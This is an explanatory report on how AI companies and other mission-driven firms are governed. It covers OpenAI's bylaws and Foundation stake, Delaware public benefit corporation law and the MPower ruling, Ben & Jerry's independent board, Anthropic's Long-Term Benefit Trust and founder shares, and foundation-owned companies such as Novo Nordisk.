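OpenAI also made its chief executive harder to remove. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by the Columbia law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk. Under bylaws from October 2025, two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must agree to remove the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The company's board had six voting non-employee directors when Schizer testified, so removing Altman took four votes and three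 directors could block it. Schizer said Altman needed two allies, which seems to count Altman's own vote as the third. With Vélez and Vince on the board, six of eight must agree.

The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three outside directors voted against him. The Foundation could also avoid the rule by replacing the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him, but all but two of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company.

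### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. In September, Altman ruled out going public that year because of the safety work ahead, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that the company is now looking at 2027.

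A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N stock is separate from the 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose OpenAI's board. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, and want the SEC to make OpenAI explain this to investors before any sale. Investors may well accept the arrangement, as they did with Anthropic's. They may also ask OpenAI to persuade the Foundation to give up the Class N stock, and the Foundation's board is free to agree.

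The Foundation will probably have to sell some ordinary shares to make large grants, and a stock market listing would make selling much easier. But those shares also help protect the directors it appoints from removal, which takes a two-thirds vote. While the Foundation holds 26%, the other shareholders need 90% of their own votes to remove a director without its support. They would need 74% if it held 10%, and only two-thirds if it sold everything. Selling everything would also give the Foundation less reason to look for overpriced contracts at OpenAI, because it would no longer lose money on them.

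## Public benefit corporation charters

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), and Elon Musk's xAI briefly held a similar status in Nevada. The status changes how far directors may favor the public over stockholders. It gives the public no shares, so in the chain from revenue to people, s stays at zero unless the company also gives shares to a foundation or fund.

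### What Delaware requires

Section 365 of Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations* law requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The law assigns no weights to these interests and sets no minimum for any of them. A public benefit corporation that earned $10 billion could probably satisfy the requirement by spending either 1% or 20% of it on its public benefit.

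The people who are meant to benefit can't sue, because directors owe them no duty under section 365. Only stockholders can, and under section 367 they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. Two percent of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation is about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could easily sue. At Anthropic, 2% would be about $28 billion at the offering price, but since its listing anyone with about 24,000 shares has qualified. If OpenAI listed, many more stockholders could sue its directors.

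Those plaintiffs would find it hard to win. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Most Delaware companies also excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though they can't excuse bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock is not normally a conflict, so a director with $1 billion of shares can put the share price ahead of the public benefit and still count as disinterested. A director who owns part of a supplier usually can't claim the same protection for a contract with that supplier, so the ordinary rules on related-party deals still matter.

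A charter can be stricter than the statute:

| Subject | Default rule | What a charter may add |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the public benefit | Every two years, to stockholders | More often, or to the public |
| Measure of success | Standards the board chooses | An outside standard or certification |
| Failure to balance | Not bad faith without a conflict of interest | Can count as bad faith or disloyalty |

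OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware a public report every year. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026), from New York University's law school, points out that the agreements don't specify what OpenAI must measure or compare itself with.

### The MPower case

A case about a student lender shows how easily a decision can pass. MPower, a PBC, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Cook (2026) recounts in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* that MPower's loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it needed new money to comply. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock and had lent it nearly $109 million offered $20 million. They wanted the right to turn their existing loans into shares at $2.04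 each, a price later raised to $2.25. The previous funding round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50. The funds would end up with about 85% of the company.

MPower's board left the decision to three directors with no interest in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser. Owners of more than half the stock asked for a vote. The three directors approved the deal without one, and stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued.

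Cook, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the case in July 2026 before any trial. The stockholders had conceded that the three directors were disinterested and had not been grossly negligent. They complained that a more thorough search might have found a better deal, but Cook pointed out that this concerned only one of the three interests that directors must balance. They also argued that no record showed any balancing. He replied that they had to produce facts to support this, and could have demanded the company's records before suing. He read the words about sound judgment as a test of waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets practically nothing in return. The deal passed that test because MPower got cash it urgently needed.

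If a foundation had owned 25% of MPower, the deal would have cut its stake to about 5%. The funds also escaped liability, because Cook held that when directors meet this test, there is no breach for anyone else to aid. Delaware's other protections for directors don't necessarily cover outsiders who help them. That difference could matter at an AI developer whose lenders and suppliers are also its shareholders. MPower may have had no better offer. A court could still look harder at a committee with a stake in the deal.

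Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) treats the ruling as the court's first on PBCs, while Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) calls it the first on the balancing test in a change of control. The plaintiffs wanted more for stockholders rather than for students. Not For Private Gain (2025) found no reported case of stockholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit since Delaware passed the law in 2013, and no Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for neglecting it. Perhaps most PBCs keep their promises, but few stockholders have a reason to sue, because winning would usually make the company spend less on them.

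### Joining and leaving

When Delaware created the form, a company needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become a PBC and two-thirds to stop being one. Legislators lowered the 90% requirement to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 they removed both special votes, so a company can now become or stop being a PBC with the ordinary majority needed to amend a charter. An owner with 35% of the votes can therefore no longer stop a PBC from dropping its purpose. Stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC also lost the right that year to have the company buy their shares at a value set by a court.

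Anthropic's founders could supply the majority needed to amend its charter, since their special share carries 50.1% of the general vote. But Delaware law requires the board to propose the amendment first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI can't change its mission without the Foundation's approval. Both companies therefore rely on their own arrangements for protection that the statute no longer provides.

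Nobody knows how many companies use the form. The Grunin Center confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations, the general name for such companies, but its figures come from 13 U.S. jurisdictions with usable public records, and Delaware isn't one of them. Colorado accounts for more than 3,000, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing. There is even less data on companies that give up the form.

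Reporting has been poor even where the law requires public reports. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray checked 100 benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had complied with the reporting requirement. The study is old and covers mostly small companies. Delaware's reports normally go only to stockholders, so outsiders can't easily check compliance there.

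Public benefit corporation (PBC) status doesn't seem to deter investors much. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021) found that nearly 300 PBCs raised about $2.5 billion in early-stage funding between 2013 and 2019. In 2021 Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, with about 99% of the votes cast in favor. But investors may accept the status so readily because it requires so little of them.

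Etsy, the online marketplace for crafts, made the opposite choice under pressure. It was never a PBC, but the nonprofit B Lab had certified it as socially responsible, and B Lab required certified companies like Etsy to become PBCs. In 2017 an activist investor pushed Etsy to cut costs, and the board replaced the chief executive. Later that year Etsy gave up its certification instead of converting. Conversion then required approval from two-thirds of the shares, so the difficulty of winning a vote may have influenced the decision as much as the legal duties of a PBC.

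### How xAI dropped the status

Musk's company xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary business in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI amended its charter again in May 2024 to end that status and did not publicly announce the change. Three months later, Musk sued OpenAI in federal court, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. xAI joined the case in November 2024 and described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025, a year after it had given up that status.

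The public learned of the change in August 2025 because LASST, a legal nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, looked through xAI's corporate filings. LASST also helped organize Not For Private Gain's campaign, so it had reasons to doubt the public benefit corporation form, but the filings are public. Nevada has stricter disclosure rules than Delaware, requiring a yearly report on a company's public benefit and, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, an outside assessment. Even so, fifteen months passed before anyone outside xAI drew attention to the change.

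No one has shown that xAI behaved differently after it gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, which is a reason to doubt that the status had restrained it. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

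### When a charity adopts the form

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026) that OpenAI used the form backwards. Delaware designed it for ordinary companies that wanted to add a public purpose, and OpenAI was a mission-driven organization that wanted to make room for profit. In the abstract, which LexBlog posted, Goldblatt describes three ways in which the law then misfires:

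- An ordinary company's directors would normally have to put profit first, so the form protects them when they favor the mission. OpenAI's directors started with a duty to the mission, so the same protection now covers them when they favor profit.
- The rule that excuses directors from damages applies to the decisions that most need policing.
- OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, which is so broad that nobody can test whether its directors gave it enough weight against profit.

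MPower supports the first and third points. Cook dismissed the case without requiring the committee to show that it had balanced the three interests, so a judge is unlikely to ask how much of OpenAI's profit should have gone to humanity. But OpenAI's charter already requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, so Goldblatt's argument applies mainly to decisions about money.

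Fried and Reiter, who worry about boards that are too strong, object that a PBC's duties don't restrain OpenAI's mission-minded directors either. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law that allows almost any balance between profit and mission won't restrain directors who favor either one too heavily.

In 2025, Not For Private Gain raised the related concern that if the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their replacements would owe the same duty to balance and might feel obliged to make the same choice. After MPower that seems unlikely, because an informed and disinterested director who chose the mission would have the same legal protection.

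### The Pentagon's demands in February 2026

Goldblatt supports his case with the two companies' dealings with the US Defense Department, which wanted wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own deal. Goldblatt reasons that OpenAI had the more elaborate structure and didn't visibly resist, while Anthropic had a thinner one and a leader willing to risk the business. He concludes that the leaders' conviction made the difference, not the corporate form.

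Both companies were PBCs and they chose differently, so PBC status doesn't settle such a question. But the comparison can't show that the status was useless. Anthropic's directors may have found it easier to refuse because the law protected them from stockholders who wanted the contract, and nobody knows what they would have done without that protection.

The companies also differed in many ways besides conviction. OpenAI announced its agreement a day after Anthropic's public refusal, so it had seen the consequences of refusing. It says its contract has stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic was negotiating, and if that is right, OpenAI may not have given way. The companies also differed in who chose their directors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) argues that structure may shape how companies weigh profit, safety and national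 security. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly because a company's structure affects who leads it and how secure that leader feels. A better test would follow one company through a change of chief executive, or compare many companies that received the same demand.

The refusal also did Anthropic less harm with the public than might have been expected. The Grunin Center notes that people removed ChatGPT from their iPhones at a rate 295% higher than before and that Claude became the most downloaded AI app. Anthropic's leaders couldn't have counted on that, so their choice was no less brave, but a refusal that wins customers is a mild test of whether a company will put its mission ahead of profit.

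### What the form protects

The best defense of the form is that it lets directors do things that might otherwise get them sued. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best price for stockholders, a rule named *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2014 that the rule stops a board from preferring the bidder who would treat workers or society best, and that the PBC law removes this restriction. Cook agreed in the MPower case that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have turned down Musk's offer without the breach of duty that Gadinis described.

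Cook left open whether judges should examine the sale of a PBC more closely than its everyday decisions and ask whether the directors balanced the three interests reasonably. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), the law firm Wachtell Lipton therefore warns that the form is "not a free pass" and advises directors to clearly identify the interests at stake.

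The protection also helps with large gifts. Anthropic's 5% commitment to its Public Benefit Fund was worth about $70 billion at the offering price, far more than the 10% guideline for an ordinary company's donations would allow. An ordinary board could have asked its stockholders to approve such a gift, but would have found it harder to defend against any who objected. The form adds less for everyday decisions, because directors of any company can use the long-run defense that Weiss described.

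The same protection covers directors who give nothing, and it also covers future directors. MPower's deal lets the two funds appoint seven directors between them. With about 85% of the stock, the funds could also vote to end MPower's PBC status, and their share would have been enough even under the two-thirds rule that Delaware dropped in 2020.

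## Mission guardians who do not own the company: Ben and Jerry's and Anthropic

The two funds that took over MPower can replace its directors because they own most of its stock. A company can deny its investors that power by giving board seats to mission guardians, people not appointed by investors who can put the company's purpose ahead of profit. Guardians without shares gain nothing from a higher share price, but they depend on rules that the owners may be able to break or rewrite. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had such guardians for a quarter-century, and Anthropic has had them since 2023.

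### The agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through a special class of shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought all of Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual division of power, which Fried and Reiter describe based on the contracts.

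Unilever owned every share of Ben & Jerry's, but the company kept its own 11-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of the independent directors. They could therefore outvote Unilever's two appointees on any board decision.

But the board's powers were narrow. It looked after the company's social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and decided how to divide the company's charitable contributions. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, who directed all the staff.

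The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for 20 years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected. If so, the directors protected the town's jobs in a way an ordinary subsidiary's board could not have. They also had other disputes with Unilever and at times considered suing.

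### The West Bank decision

Avi Zinger had made Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s and sold it both there and in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because sales in the occupied territory were inconsistent with its values. The announcement added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Although the board could decide what the company stood for, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, controlled the website and included that sentence against the board's wishes. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

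Fried and Reiter argue that the decision was outside the board's authority. The contracts listed 11 priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and described the mission as nonpartisan. But the company's articles committed it to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". The directors could reasonably cite that line, and the contracts did not name a neutral person to decide who was right.

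After the announcement, at least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, politicians from both parties criticized the boycott, and Zinger and some Unilever investors sued. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period. But Unilever had also published disappointing results that week, and the press blamed rising commodity costs. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a thousandth of the company's value of about $150 billion, so selling it can't have moved the price much. The dispute certainly cost Unilever money and took up its attention, but nobody has shown that it cost billions.

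In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the West Bank outright, including the right to use the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. The board sued a week later, but a federal judge refused to block the transfer. The directors' attempt to end sales in the West Bank therefore led to a deal that lets Zinger sell the ice cream there indefinitely. Their one small gain was that Ben & Jerry's itself no longer profited from those sales.

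### How the board lost its seats

Unilever and the board settled the lawsuit in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found this reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and censoring statements about Gaza, and later of censoring statements about President Trump. Unilever denied the claims.

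The charitable money was easier to stop than the board's activism. By 2025 Ben & Jerry's was giving about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity, although the 2000 agreement had guaranteed contributions for only ten years. Unilever demanded an audit and ended the payments in June 2025, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. It had some reason to ask for an audit. Fried and Reiter mention a complaint to the tax authorities about $104,000 the foundation paid to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that Mittal ran while she was a foundation trustee. The complaint doesn't prove that the payment was improper, but the payment was a charity's version of a related-party deal. Guardians need oversight too, but here the company checking them was also their opponent in court.

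The foundation owned no part of Ben & Jerry's, so it had no dividends to replace the lost payments. In July 2026, it warned that its operations were at risk (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Ben & Jerry's new owner replied that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money.

That owner was The Magnum Ice Cream Company, into which Unilever had moved its ice cream brands before completing the separation in December 2025. Around the same time, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, and to require them to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The limit made Mittal and two others ineligible, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left. Under the 2000 agreement, only the independent directors could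 remove one of their own, but the new eligibility rules had emptied all nine of their seats.

The former directors challenged the new rules in the lawsuit they had already begun. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that on 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of another. He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still contest the eligibility rules, and the claims about unpaid money can continue for now. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

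Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen called the appointments improper and part of an attempt to undermine the social mission. A company spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement required. The three have worked on environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026), so they may be outspoken. But Magnum had earlier indicated that it would appoint a new chair, who would then choose the other directors. Directors chosen that way would indirectly owe their seats to the owner they are supposed to resist.

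In September, Magnum described Mittal as "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

### Anthropic's trust in 2023

Anthropic gave its trustees their power through a class of stock. That matters in light of Castel's ruling because Delaware law lets any stockholder ask a court to decide who has validly won or lost a board seat. If Anthropic's founders refused to recognize a director, the trustees could go to court in their own right.

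Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in October 2023. The trust holds Class T stock, which let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The last step was due by May 2027, but Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trust got its majority early. By April 2026 it had elected four of the seven directors.

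The trust has up to five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first five, and the trustees have since chosen their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Trustees can ask for the information they need, though the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets.

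Anthropic's trust exists for a purpose and, unlike a private trust, has no beneficiaries who could sue. Its purpose is the same as the company's, so trustees must weigh humanity's long-term benefit together with profit and the interests of others the company affects. Only the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust in court. If the trustees grew too close to the founders, no member of the public could sue them. An attorney general probably couldn't either, because the trust isn't a charity.

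The designers allowed three ways to change the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The last of these is an investor override, which Morley and colleagues call a "failsafe" for stockholders. The majority needed to use it rises over time, because experience will accumulate and commitment will matter more as the technology grows more powerful. Anthropic didn't publish the percentage, and Fried and Reiter still could not find it in May 2026.

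### What the October 2026 prospectus changed

The trust keeps its main power under the terms described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the company's public offering. The trust's Class T share elects and can generally remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The share has no vote on other stockholder matters.

The prospectus also added the founders' Class F share, whose 50.1% of the general vote is enough to elect the remaining directors. If most of the seven co-founders can't agree on how to vote, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so ordinary investors would decide the outcome. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the share. Because one group holds more than half the votes, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may go without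 the independent pay and nominating committees that Nasdaq otherwise requires.

The other new class, Class E, is for employees other than the co-founders and votes only on certain matters. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

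| | Spring 2026 | After the public offering |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | Four of seven | A majority |
| Who elects the others | Holders of preferred and ordinary stock | The founders' share, in practice |
| Who can overrule the trust | An undisclosed supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| When the trust's power ends | No fixed date | No fixed date |
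| When the founders' share lapses | Not applicable | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |

The power to override the guardians has therefore largely moved from investors to the founders and staff, whom the guardians are supposed to watch. In the spring each founder held slightly less than 2% of the company, so other investors together held more than 86% and could probably have used the override without any founder's support. Anthropic now warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any stockholder vote.

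The founders keep control until at least five of the seven have left the company that holds the Class F share. If three remain, two of them could presumably decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote. Once the share lapses, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust's power to choose a majority of directors does not expire, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees would gain most of their independence once the trust's creators had gone, and they would still choose their own successors.

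### A dispute over shares for the public

Suppose Anthropic's share price reaches $124.50, about the level at which its board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund. The company would be worth roughly $2.1 trillion and the addition about $42 billion. Suppose also that the trustees want the public to have the shares, while the founders want the company to keep them to pay for computing power. Issuing the shares would also reduce the value of the founders' own holdings by about $4 billion, though they have pledged to give most of those holdings away.

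1. The trustees have no vote on the gift itself, so they try to persuade the board. Its seven members include four Class T directors and three whom the founders' share elected.
2. The three vote against the gift. It passes only if all four Class T directors support it. In April 2026 one of the four was Daniela Amodei, herself a co-founder. If a Class T director in her position sides with the founders, the gift fails by four votes to three.
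3. The trustees remove that director and elect someone else. The founders can't stop them, because the Class F share doesn't count in Class T elections. The new director has to use independent judgment and might agree with the founders, but suppose this one doesn't. The gift now passes by four votes to three.
4. The founders look for a way around the board. They can't pack it with friends if the rule in the spring 2026 charter still applies, since the trust would have to consent or receive at least half of any new seats. They can't amend the charter by themselves either, because Delaware law requires the board to propose the amendment.
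5. The founders ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. At least four of the seven founders have to agree before the Class F share can vote their way. If the employees join them, the trustees lose. If the employees refuse, the public gets its $42 billion.

So the trustees prevail unless most founders and enough of the staff unite against them. The staff would have a reason to object, because new shares for the fund would dilute theirs too. But many have pledged part of their stock to charity and might like the idea.

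The employees' vote could make a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023 less destructive, because staff who opposed the guardians could outvote them without threatening to resign. It would also make the guardians easier to resist, since an employee risks little by voting, while moving to Microsoft would have meant giving up a job and perhaps a lot of stock. A trustee who expects to lose such a vote may decide not to start the argument, and outsiders would never hear about it.

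### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter begin with the guardians' incentives. A company can pay a manager more when profits rise, but nobody can measure how much a guardian has benefited humanity, so a bonus can't reward guardians for doing so. The guardians are also "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves, because investors can't dismiss them.

Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little. The legal scholars Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, whom Fried and Reiter quote, argue that public-interest directors at companies like OpenAI usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage, so their influence is "largely symbolic". Anthropic's trustees control a board majority, which gives them more formal power than such directors. But under the pre-offering charter, certain major decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors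 or one director chosen by investors. Four of seven directors is only 57%, which falls short of that threshold. The rule was one of the preferred stockholders' rights, which normally end when a company goes public.

Anthropic's conduct offers some support for the critics. In February 2026 it relaxed its commitment to pause work on a dangerous model, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The trustees were in office then, but outsiders can't tell whether they objected. They may have agreed that pausing alone would achieve little.

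Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Of the five original trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah remains, and he chairs the trust. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but by October he was no longer a trustee. Shah's current colleagues are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. But a good governance body may be what the public needs for the narrower question of who gets Anthropic's money. Bernanke is well able to read a supplier's contract, and Shah once helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

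Frequent turnover is harder to defend, because a trustee who leaves after a few months has barely learned how the company works, while the founders have been there from the start. One-year terms do make trustees review each other often, as intended.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They say guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI hurt or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what the guardians wanted, a result they call "double trouble". An investor override reduces this danger mainly by deterrence, since directors who know that stockholders can dismiss them have a reason to compromise. Fried and Reiter think stockholders would rarely use the override if humanity were really at risk, because they would share the danger and would fear public anger or government intervention. They concede that the override also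 weakens the guardians and makes them more likely to give in to commercial pressure.

The deterrent might not work that reliably. Stockholders might help to prevent a danger that is obvious to everyone, but guardians matter most when the evidence is disputed and caution is expensive, and stockholders could then sincerely believe that the trustees were being unreasonable. The deterrent might also be weak when only money is at stake. A supplier's contract that costs the public $5 billion threatens nobody's life, and few journalists would notice if stockholders removed the directors who had opposed it.

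Another reading of the two failures is that the guardians had enough power to start a fight but not to win it. At Ben & Jerry's, they could make an announcement, but Unilever controlled the licensee's future, the budget and the staff. At OpenAI, they could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't keep the researchers. Reducing guardians' power further, as an override does, would prevent some fights, but so would giving them the means to carry out their decisions, such as their own lawyers, money and a clear right to sue. Investors would like the second remedy much less, and Fried and Reiter would reply that it lets bad guardians do more damage.

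Morley and colleagues defend the override on other grounds. They call the trust "a kind of modest experiment", which might need correcting. Anthropic's founders also believed that the company could lead on safety only if it led commercially, and it could hardly do that if investors feared trustees whom nobody could remove. This is a strong argument for an override that investors control, but a weaker one now that the override appears to need the founders' consent, because investors would have no remedy if trustees and founders acted together. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the new structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns but concentrates authority in a small group.

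Both sides in this debate have some connection to the companies. Morley, Berger and Simmerman worked for Anthropic. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes in the paper. These connections don't make either side's arguments wrong, but few people have studied these contracts closely without also having worked on them.

### How much three companies can prove

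Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission can sharply conflict with profit. Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose the arrangement, while OpenAI inherited it from its start as a nonprofit. Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla also answer to bodies with a mission but have no outside investors. At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the controlling body mostly wants the company to make money.

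Ben & Jerry's has had guardians for 25 years, OpenAI for nearly eight and Anthropic for more than three, which makes about 37 years in total. There have been two open breakdowns in that time, or about one every 18 years. If the risk were constant and the same at all three companies, two breakdowns in 37 years would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every five years to one every 150. Three years without an open breakdown at Anthropic would be unsurprising at almost any rate in that range, so they can't show that its override works. Fried and Reiter make the same point, listing the company's youth and the particular people in charge among the other possible explanations for the lack of a breakdown.

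The risk is unlikely to be constant anyway. Nobody in 2000 expected an ice cream company's board to split with its owner over the West Bank, and most of that year's directors had left by 2021. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. They also warn regulators not to rely on such guardians, because if one AI company gives up a profitable but harmful project, a competitor without guardians can take it over. That warning applies less to sharing profits, because if Anthropic's trustees secure another 2% for the public, no competitor can undo the gift by sharing less of its own profits.

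## Companies owned by foundations

Anthropic's trustees and Ben & Jerry's independent directors had a say in running a company but received none of its profits. Many companies in northern Europe, especially in Denmark, are controlled by a foundation that can outvote the other shareholders and also collects a large share of the profits. Some have kept this arrangement for more than a century.

### How a founder gives a company away

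The founder transfers shares to a foundation, often late in life or by will, and can't take them back. The foundation has no owners, so the founder's heirs can't inherit the shares or divide them up, according to an article published by the Carlsberg Foundation. A deed fixes the foundation's purpose, which its board has a duty to pursue. Deeds often name both the long-term development of the company and gifts to good causes, though some foundations support the founder's descendants instead. The company pays dividends to the foundation, which spends them on grants.

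A growing company usually needs outside money, and each new share it sells reduces the foundation's percentage stake. Many foundation-owned companies therefore sell the public shares that carry few votes. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has about 1.07 billion A shares with ten votes each and 3.39 billion B shares with one vote each, according to a company filing. Only the B shares trade on the stock market. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares and some B shares through its holding company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* puts its stake at 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. Novo Nordisk could issue another 7.7 billion B shares, almost tripling its total, before the foundation lost its majority of the votes, and the foundation would then own only about a tenth of the company.

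A foundation with 77% of the votes and 28% of the cash-flow rights has no owner who could pocket diverted money, so it is less dangerous than the earlier model of tunneling would suggest. The remaining risk is that its board members have business interests of their own.

The foundation's money in 2025 came from two sources, and it gave away a little over half of the total:

| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | DKK billion |
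|---|---|
| Dividends from Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis | 15.4 |
| Returns on other investments | 5.8 |
| Grants | 10.9 |
| Investments with a charitable purpose | 0.9 |

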